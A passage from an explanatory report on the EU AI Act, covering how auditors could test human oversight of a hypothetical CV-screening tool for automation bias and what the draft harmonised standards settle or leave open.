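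| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | A signed statement that the recruiter has read a warning | Show some recruiters a wrong recommendation and others none, and compare their decisions on the same CVs |
| Interpret the output correctly | A manual that explains the scores | Ask the recruiter to explain ten scores and act on them |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | A policy that permits overrides, and a button for them | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many the recruiter overrides |
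| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | A stop button and a written procedure | Hold an unannounced drill and see what happens to half-processed applications |

The two kinds of check can easily give different results. The manual may correctly define a score of 70 as ranking above 70% of the other applicants, while recruiters take it to mean a 70% chance of doing the job well. When most applicants are good, that mistake would lead recruiters to turn down suitable people.

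Likewise, a policy may permit overrides while working conditions discourage them, as when a manager counts CVs processed per hour and every override needs a written explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight that an auditor might miss by checking only documents. For example, overriding the system should not harm overseers' careers, and their training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

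Reversing an output is also harder than overriding it. Once the tool has sent a rejection, the recruiter has to find the applicant and reopen the application, so a good test includes decisions that have already taken effect. A stop button has a similar problem if it halts the ranking but not a scheduled batch of rejection emails.

The provider has to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Suppose one employer uses the CV tool to sort 50 applications a month, which a recruiter reads anyway, and another lets it reject 10,000 applicants a week. An auditor could reasonably accept training records and a short exercise for the first use but insist on a test with planted errors for the second. Neither qualifier applies to the basic requirement that people can oversee the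 system effectively, so a provider can't use proportionality to defend oversight that does not work at all.

### Who has to make oversight work

Article 14 puts its duties on the provider, which can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer here is the employer that buys the CV tool. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to VDE, a German engineering association, deployers must also follow the instructions for use and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

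*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this division does not match the causes of the problem. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices. The provider controls the interface and instructions. The deployer controls the workload, working conditions and choice of staff, all of which can make people rely on a system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think deployers should also have to make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. This is an interpretation of Articles 14 and 26 read together, since Article 26 does not mention the bias.

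The provider's conformity assessment takes place before the sale, so it can't include observations of the employer's recruiters using the tool. A provider might test the tool with rested volunteers who review 10 CVs an hour, and an employer might then expect its recruiters to review 100. The provider could test several speeds and state in the instructions the fastest one at which overseers still caught enough errors. An auditor who later visits the employer could compare that speed with the recruiters' actual speed.

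### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the possible methods on a scale from simple checklists to experiments. With its sample checklist items, an auditor would check whether somebody has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, whether the overseer has received "adequate training", and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could go through such a list in an afternoon and use much the same list at each company.

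The main objection to checklists is that a company can tick every item while its overseers miss most of the errors. Checklists also leave more open to interpretation than they seem to, because somebody still has to decide what training is "adequate". Adding detail helps only up to a point. As Langer and colleagues observe, a list could go on to cover the overseer's skills, the longest permissible shift and endless other conditions, at any level of detail.

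In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups different explanations of the same scores. Experiments are much closer to what the law requires, but they are expensive. If a recruiter needs three minutes per CV, a test with 200 CVs takes ten hours, and a company with 12 recruiters would lose 120 hours of work. It would also have to pay people trained in psychology or a related field to design the test and analyse the results, and reliable conclusions often take several studies.

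The results may also apply only to the setting the researchers studied. A person supervising an autonomous vehicle has to stay alert for long periods, while a person overseeing a hiring tool may need training in ethical reasoning, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the other. Even for a single system, it is unclear whether a company should repeat the experiment after each update or change of staff.

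Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best one possible. If recruiters overrode 0.2% of the CV tool's recommendations, the company could present this as proof that the tool is accurate, but it could also present a 15% override rate as proof that the recruiters are vigilant. The obvious defence is to make the company write down, before it sees any results, who will oversee the tool, how fast they will work, and what share of errors they must catch. Article 9 already requires thresholds to be set in advance for testing the system itself.

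The proposed solution is to combine checklists with experiments, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This is sensible, but it would never trigger an experiment in the most dangerous case, where ineffective oversight clearly passes the checklist. It might be better to use the checklist to fail some systems without an experiment, such as one that nobody can stop, and to test those that pass, with more thorough tests where errors do more harm.

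Drug developers already have to validate the controls they rely on, which provides a precedent for the second step. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, treats human review as another control that must be evaluated directly, including its timing and the ways it can fail. An approval step can come too late or give the reviewer too little information, and an auditor who checked only that the policy requires approval would miss both faults.

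### An invented test of one overseer

Suppose an auditor takes 200 of the CV tool's recommendations, deliberately makes 40 of them wrong, and gives them all to a recruiter. The recruiter does not know which ones are wrong or how many. The recruiter overrides 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations and 8 of the 160 correct ones.

| | Overrides | Accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 28 (hits) | 12 (misses) | 40 |
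| Correct recommendation | 8 (false alarms) | 152 | 160 |

The hit rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%, and the false alarm rate is 8 out of 160, or 5%. The auditor needs both rates, because a recruiter who overrode everything would have a hit rate of 100%, and one who overrode nothing would reach the correct answer in 80% of cases without catching any errors.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime (d′). The formula, as given in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), is

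d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.70) is 0.52 and Z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.2. If the recruiter overrode wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, d′ would be zero. Z is infinite for a perfect hit rate, so if the recruiter had caught all 40, the auditor would enter 39.5 out of 40 instead.

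A second measure, the criterion c, shows how much evidence the recruiter wants before overriding. (This is the psychologists' sense of "criterion", not the auditors'.) c is minus half the sum of the two Z values, which gives 0.56. Zero would mean no leaning either way, so this recruiter is rather reluctant to override. A colleague more willing to override might catch 34 of the 40 errors but wrongly override 22 correct recommendations. The colleague's d′ would be about 2.1, nearly the same as the recruiter's, and c would be close to zero. The two can tell good recommendations from bad about equally well, but the colleague needs less evidence to override.

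*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. People who used the second kind kept roughly the same threshold for evidence as people without AI. A direct recommendation can shift that threshold without visibly changing performance, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy could miss the shift.

In the mathematical model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the best threshold for accepting an AI's advice depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. If they are about equally accurate, people do best when they don't lean toward accepting or rejecting advice. If the AI is more accurate, they do best by accepting more of it.

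The auditor now has to decide whether the recruiter passes. Suppose the provider set a minimum hit rate of 60%. It could have derived this from its risk assessment. If the tool makes 50 harmful errors per 1,000 recommendations and the provider considers 20 acceptable, overseers must catch 30 of the 50. The recruiter's 70% is above that minimum. But with only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions), so the true rate could plausibly be below 60%. Whether the estimate or the lower bound has to reach 60% is one of the choice points between clause and verdict, and the auditor should settle it before the test.

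If the criterion applies to the lower bound, the recruiter would have to catch 31 of the 40 planted errors. Alternatively, the auditor could plant 100 errors. If the recruiter caught 70 of them, the lower bound would be just above 60%.

Even a clear pass might not mean that oversight reduces errors in practice, because the auditor made a fifth of the test recommendations wrong, and a good tool makes far fewer mistakes. In the test, the recruiter cut wrong decisions from 40 to 20 (12 misses and 8 false alarms). Suppose the tool is wrong in 2% of 10,000 real cases. At the same rates, the recruiter would catch 140 of the 200 errors but wrongly override 490 correct recommendations, resulting in 550 wrong decisions instead of 200. At these rates, oversight reduces the total only if the tool is wrong more than about 6.7% of the time.

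That may still be acceptable if the errors the recruiter catches are much more serious than the ones the recruiter adds. Rejecting a qualified applicant because of a disability is worse than inviting one unsuitable person to an interview. The auditor then has to weigh the two kinds of error, because d′ does not account for how serious each one is.

The hit rate might also fall when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in artificial images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An auditor can make the test more realistic by planting a few errors at a time in ordinary work over several months, as long as someone intercepts them before they affect real applicants.

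The test also requires an answer key. The key is easy to write if the tool has rejected someone for lacking a licence that their CV clearly mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a harder case, where a hiring tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will be below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's own measure. An overseer might still judge the process fair, and European discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context.

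The auditor could ask three experienced recruiters to judge each case and use only the cases they agree on. That would give a reliable answer key, but the test would leave out the disputed cases, where an overseer's judgment matters most.

### How well people catch AI errors

Experiments give auditors good reason not to assume that overseers will catch errors, although the results vary a lot. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's answer on whether the percentage was above or below 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

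The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). Those 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher, and an auditor should not conclude that the experts resisted 93% of bad advice. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger, which a test that only counts errors would miss.

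People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common than switching to incorrect advice. The experiment measured only one form of automation bias and did not cover omissions, in which people overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it. The planted errors in the CV test should therefore include both wrong recommendations, such as the rejection of a good applicant, and omissions, such as a forged certificate that the tool does not flag.

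The effort needed to correct an error also affects oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An auditor can easily check the effort involved by counting the steps it takes to accept a recommendation and to override one.

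Studies of automation bias may differ in their results partly because they recruit different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for work they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them. A few others also used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. There are too few studies to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having a stake in the task. Still, a provider should probably test oversight with the kind of people who will do the job, since hiring strangers online could make good oversight look bad.

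Human involvement can also introduce unfairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. An auditor of the CV tool should therefore compare the recruiter's hits and false alarms for different ethnic groups. The auditor has to plan the test with this comparison in mind, because a group that makes up 3.5% of applicants would account for only one or two of 40 errors planted at random.

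The behaviour of human overseers can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits. A test in the first month of use could have given a quite different result from one a few years later.

### Proving awareness of automation bias

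The duty concerning automation bias is particularly difficult to enforce. Article 14, which is to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, but it is debatable whether the provider is responsible for overseers actually being aware or only for giving them the means to be.

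Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than put a warning on the screen. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which they say would mean little if nobody had to check whether the warnings worked. They suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider failed to enable awareness of it.

But awareness of automation bias doesn't guarantee good decisions, and isn't always necessary for them. A recruiter may explain the bias correctly in a quiz and follow a wrong recommendation ten minutes later. Another may never have heard of it but still catch errors because the employer allows enough time for each CV. An auditor who takes the word "aware" literally would pass the first recruiter and fail the second, although the second protects applicants better.

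It is also hard to prove that the bias caused a particular decision. One bad hire is rarely enough evidence, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the tool. Psychologists usually need many decisions and a comparison group to show the bias, and recreating the situation for a court case would probably be too slow and costly. Standardised tests might one day help, but psychologists still dispute how well the closest precedent, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour.

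Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on expert testimony for now. An expert could review what the provider told overseers about the bias and check the times of their decisions. If a recruiter approved 300 rankings in ten minutes, an average of two seconds each, that would be stronger evidence than any questionnaire about awareness. An ordinary auditor could also use decision times, as long as the system records them.

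If auditors focus on excessive trust, providers could encourage too many overrides. A screen that warned recruiters about every recommendation would probably raise the hit rate, but it could also raise the false alarm rate. The deployer would then lose the benefit of good recommendations that recruiters rejected, and some applicants would lose interviews they deserved. A test that reports both rates would reveal this problem.

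An employer that passes an audit under Article 14 could still break the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, about credit scores, the Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even if a person had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can still count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties. If recruiters followed the CV tool almost every time, the employer would have reason to worry, even if every recruiter knew about automation bias.

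### The Commission's guidelines and the draft standard

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help an auditor decide whether a system is high-risk, but do not provide a test of oversight. Under these guidelines, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve each decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* adds that the drafts treat oversight as a compliance requirement for high-risk systems. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that the Commission also planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those would be a more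 natural place for advice on testing oversight.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until October 2026. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one heading for awareness of automation bias and another for "Testing for automation bias", so the committee apparently does not consider a warning sufficient. The draft also has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state, so an auditor could not easily accept one button as proof of all four.

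The draft sorts oversight measures into three groups: reviews after the event, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also covers reaction times, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. These headings should lead a provider to consider when a person could still prevent the harm. For the CV tool, a weekly review might be enough if rejections go out once a month, but not if they go out within minutes.

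According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. It therefore focuses on the provider, as Article 14 does, but one clause covers measures that deployers carry out, with limits on the risk that may remain. An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers the same subject but, as its title indicates, offers only guidance.

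The European draft covers both awareness of automation bias and testing for it in less than a page. The rules for face recognition and other remote biometric identification, for which the Act itself already requires two people to confirm a match, take up about two pages. A section of less than a page can require providers to test their overseers, but it can hardly specify how many errors to plant, who should take part and what hit rate is enough for each use, including exam scoring, hiring and surgery.

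## What do harmonised standards settle, and what do they leave open?

A company that follows a harmonised standard does not have to defend its reading of every open term alone. In its FAQ on these standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. Auditors should benefit too, because they could check the CV company's data against clauses that experts had already worked out instead of interpreting "sufficiently representative" themselves. How much this helps depends on what the clauses contain, and many clauses in the drafts published so far leave the hardest choices to the provider.

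### From the request to the Official Journal

The Commission starts the process by sending the European standards bodies a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. CEN and CENELEC received the first one on AI in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

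A joint committee called JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies and write the texts in working groups. Seven European Commission officials follow the work as observers, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. They attend meetings and explain the Act, but do not vote or draft.

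When a working group finishes a draft, the Commission sees it before CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. A draft needs enough of these bodies in favour, and enough support when their votes are weighted by population. If it fails, the committee revises it and the bodies vote again.

The standard on quality management took this longer route. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), produced for the committee, reports that the draft missed both voting thresholds and drew 1,288 comments at the enquiry that closed in January 2026. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the disputed comments. The formal vote closed on 11 June, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the adoption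 of the standard, EN 18286:2026, to 12 July.

Other drafts may take a shorter route. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures from October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at the enquiry could skip the formal vote, in which case the committee would deal with the comments only in the next version. A valid objection that a clause is too vague to audit could therefore go unaddressed until the second edition, while providers rely on the first.

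A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only after the Commission has assessed it, found it satisfactory and published its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. EN 18286 reached this stage on 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the first request. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally if it thinks the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

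### How far the presumption reaches

Each cited standard has an annex, called Annex ZA in the drafts for the AI Act, that maps the legal requirements to the clauses that cover them. An auditor should read this annex first, because the presumption of conformity applies only to requirements in the mapping.

Suppose the annex of a future data standard matched the duty on representative data to a clause on sampling but had no entry for the duty to consider the setting where people will use the system. The CV company could follow every clause and still have to prove, without the standard's help, that data from Poland suit a tool it sells in Spain. Davenport's working group on data left a similar gap when it omitted the provision on using sensitive data to detect bias.

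EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to make sure it complies. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The CV company can now rely on a standard for how it organises its work, but not for whether its data are representative or whether recruiters can oversee the tool.

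Auditors also have to watch out for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It covers a similar subject and many companies already know it, but it has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission decided that it could not serve for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put it to an enquiry as a possible European standard. If they adopt it, a provider could truthfully advertise that it follows a European standard on managing AI and still have no presumption of conformity.

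### The state of the drafts

By the second half of 2026, the committee had finished only one of the main standards, EN 18286. The table draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, the February ETUC newsletter, and the public samples of the drafts.

| Subject | Document | Latest stage found in these sources |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Reference in the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
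| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development in July 2026 |
| Logging, international draft | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry until 10 February 2026; in development in July |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Data quality, and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026; the committee had aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June |
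| Accuracy and robustness | Numbered prEN 18229-2 in February | Working group's final text due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. In February a single document covered logging, transparency and oversight. By July the committee had split it into three, which changed the numbering. An auditor who finds "prEN 18229-2" in a provider's files should check the date, because the number has referred to two different subjects within a few months.

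### The rule against vague requirements

Standards committees may write only requirements that somebody can objectively verify. This rule is in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, which contain the drafting rules for international standards and are the basis for CEN and CENELEC's own. The Directives specifically exclude phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. A committee that followed the rule could not put "sufficiently representative" into a standard, although the phrase appears in the EU's law.

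Under the same Directives, standards should preferably set requirements for performance rather than design. A ladder standard, for example, would state the load a rung must bear and let the manufacturer choose the material. Such a requirement gives an auditor both a measure and a threshold.

The Commission applies similar criteria when it assesses a finished standard. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, it uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance with the law in an objectively verifiable way. The Commission tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

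Under the same checklist, a standard should also avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably. If drafters copy "sufficiently representative" from Article 10, nobody can verify the clause. If they write that a group's share of the data may fall short by at most 20%, they have arguably interpreted the article. A clause that requires the provider to choose a limit, justify it and document it avoids both problems, because an auditor can verify that the provider has done so. This is probably one reason the drafts rely so much on procedures, though the Commission has not said so.

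### What four clauses settle

A requirement in a standard can fix a result that must be true at the end or a procedure that the provider must follow. It can also leave an open term for whoever applies it to interpret. The table sorts requirements from two public samples. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes part of the October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286, which the committee later revised, so the final wording may differ. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228.

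| Requirement | Type | What an auditor can verify | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's compliance strategy must be available as documented information (EN 18286 draft, 4.4.1) | Result | Whether the document exists and covers the five listed elements | Whether the strategy is a good one |
| The provider must determine and systematically review the legal requirements for its systems (EN 18286 draft, 4.2) | Procedure | Whether there is a list, and whether staff reviewed it as planned | How often to review it, and what the requirements mean |
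| The provider must maintain any process "necessary" for the "effectiveness" of its quality management system in meeting legal requirements (EN 18286 draft, 4.1) | Passes open terms on | Whether the provider did what it planned | Which processes are necessary, and how effective they must be |
| The provider must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk (prEN 18228, scope) | Procedure that passes "acceptable" on | Whether criteria exist and whether the system meets them | How much risk is acceptable |

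The only result in the table is that a document exists. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, accurately describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Such processes are useful, but they can still produce a bad system.

A definition can make an open term checkable without settling how good the results must be. The draft of EN 18286, for example, defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which a company carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Suppose the CV company plans to test its recruiters twice a year and wants them to catch 40% of the tool's errors. It runs both tests, and the recruiters catch 42%. By this definition, the company has been fully effective, although its recruiters missed most of the errors. A competitor that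 aimed for 90% and reached 80% has been less effective, although its recruiters caught nearly twice the share of errors.

An auditor can object that a target of 40% is too low for oversight to be "effective" under Article 14. The clause requires effectiveness in meeting legal requirements, and the draft defines quality objectives as measurable goals for making sure that those requirements are consistently met. But to make that objection, the auditor has to interpret Article 14, which the standard might have been expected to make unnecessary.

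Another clause of the same draft lets providers meet the requirements on data, oversight and the rest through harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), other standards, or a solution of their own. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and uses a method it developed internally after a thorough risk assessment. Until the data standard is finished, the CV company could likewise follow EN 18286 and use its own method for Article 10. EN 18286 would then give the company's auditor a well-organised file, but no criterion for judging the data.

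The risk management draft is more substantive. It treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its headings include a policy for setting risk acceptability criteria, a test plan, checks that protective measures work, and a file for the records. Like Article 9, it separates each remaining risk from the overall remaining risk, with a section on criteria for each. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

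Suppose one provider decides that its hiring tool may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and another allows 5%. Both criteria are objective, since anyone with the right data can check them. For every 10,000 qualified applicants, the first limit permits 200 wrongful rejections and the second permits 500. An auditor who measured a rate of 3% in both tools would fail the stricter provider and pass the other.

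An auditor can still challenge the lenient limit by comparing the tool with its competitors, because both the draft and Article 8 require providers to take the state of the art into account. The draft defines the state of the art in terms of current, generally accepted good practice, not experimental research. The draft's annexes on evidence for the criteria and on interference with fundamental rights are "informative", which means that they give guidance but don't add requirements.

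Such procedures still narrow the auditor's discretion, because a written limit is hard to relax after a disappointing test. An authority can also compare providers' files and notice when one provider tolerates far more risk than the rest.

### Why there are so few numbers

Harmonised standards for ordinary products often contain numerical limits. Under the European toy safety standard, a toy for children under three fails the choking test if it, or a part that comes off it, fits entirely inside a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide. The same limit works for every toy because the hazard and the size of a toddler's throat don't change from one toy to the next.

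EN 18286 and prEN 18228 are horizontal standards, meaning they apply across sectors. Suppose they allowed an AI system to be wrong in 1% of cases. A CV tool that handles 10,000 applications would then make 100 mistaken rankings, and some people would miss out on an interview as a result. In 10,000 robot-assisted operations, the same error rate could mean 100 injured patients. A single limit would be either dangerously lax for surgery or so strict that it might keep every hiring tool off the market.

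Harms to fundamental rights are especially hard to put on one scale. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of severity from the risk management draft and notes that the definition does not imply a numerical measure. For rights, an assessor has to consider the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone, and whether the victims are children or others at particular risk. There is no common unit for comparing a lost interview with an unfairly marked exam. The risk management draft also has a section on how the protection of fundamental rights varies, and national bodies in other countries might not vote for a figure based on one country's discrimination law.

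Numbers would also become outdated quickly, and changing one would take another round of drafting and voting. A duty to consider the state of the art doesn't need to be rewritten as the field advances, but it leaves more to judgement.

A standard can specify how to measure something without setting a threshold. According to ETUC, the draft on data quality defines metrics and methods for assessing whether a data set is representative, relevant, complete and correct. If the final standard prescribed Auditor A's comparison with the group's share of applicants, both auditors of the CV tool would have to calculate the shortfall of 14%. That could settle much of their argument, but they could still disagree about whether 14% is too much.

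Thresholds are more likely to come from standards for a single type of product, where the drafters know who could get hurt and how. A committee on fall detectors could sensibly decide what share of falls a device must detect. But the AI Act lists many high-risk uses, and nobody has yet written such standards for most of them.

### Who should make these choices

Legal scholars questioned the legitimacy of relying on harmonised standards as soon as the Commission proposed the Act. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, where private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would decide what the law requires in practice. They added that the European Parliament would have no binding veto over the standards.

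Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt examined three options for the committee in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). It could answer hard moral questions itself, though it has no democratic mandate to do so. It could write down only what everybody already agrees on, which would leave developers or users to decide what fairness requires. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt preferred the third option, in which the committee would require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting so that people with legitimate authority over a particular use have the information to decide.

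The public drafts suggest that the committee has mostly avoided answering the moral questions. The risk management draft lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, so the fear that private experts would secretly decide how much discrimination is tolerable looks overstated, at least for that standard. The outcome is closer to what Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned about for a committee that sticks to consensus. A company with a commercial interest in a lenient limit chooses the limit, and in most high-risk areas it also assesses its own compliance.

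Critics also object to the secrecy of the process. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents. The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that CEN and CENELEC keep minutes and member lists on a members' platform, and that data protection and copyright prevent wider sharing. It added that anyone could apply to take part through a national standards body.

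Part of the Commission's defence is that translating law into technical specifications takes people who know the industry, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which exclude people with conflicts of interest, would keep out anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but a much weaker one against publishing who their experts work for.

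The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committee. The Commission reports, citing a spring 2025 survey, that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. ETUC says 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded and cautions that they may not be representative. If the Commission's figure refers to those who responded, it means at least 74 people. If the 49 who did not respond all come from industry, the share among all eligible participants could be as low as 38%. "Independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted to know who those clients are. A headcount also does not show who has time to draft. The EU gives ETUC about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, of which AI is one part.

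The Commission also points to the safeguards around the committee. It reviews each standard before citing it, member states and the Parliament can object afterwards, and Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, for example if standards arrive late or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. But by its own account, the Commission may check whether a standard fits the law and may not interfere with the technical content if it does. A draft that properly requires providers to set a risk limit could therefore pass review without any public official considering what the limit should be. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. Officials would have a stronger mandate than a private committee to set a limit, but they would find it just as hard to choose one number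 that suits both hiring and surgery.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, noted that CEN and CENELEC have to make discretionary choices as well as technical ones. The decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the standards was meaningful. The Ombudsman therefore found no maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies more open and suggested ways to do so.

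The Ombudsman clearly sided with the Commission on the complaint, but only on the narrow question of whether the Commission had behaved properly, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and has no power over CEN or CENELEC. It is up to legislators to decide whether a private committee should be doing this work at all.

### What the courts have held

In October 2016, the Court of Justice ruled for the first time on the legal status of harmonised standards. It held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it, so the Court can interpret it. The Court also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting closely and check the final text. The case concerned a youth centre in Dublin built by James Elliott Construction, where floors and ceilings cracked because the crushed stone beneath the floors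 contained pyrite and swelled. The contract required stone that complied with the Irish version of a harmonised standard.

In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards (mostly on toys) that the standards bodies sell. The Commission refused, and in March 2024 the Court ruled against it. The Court held that because these standards were part of EU law, there was an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

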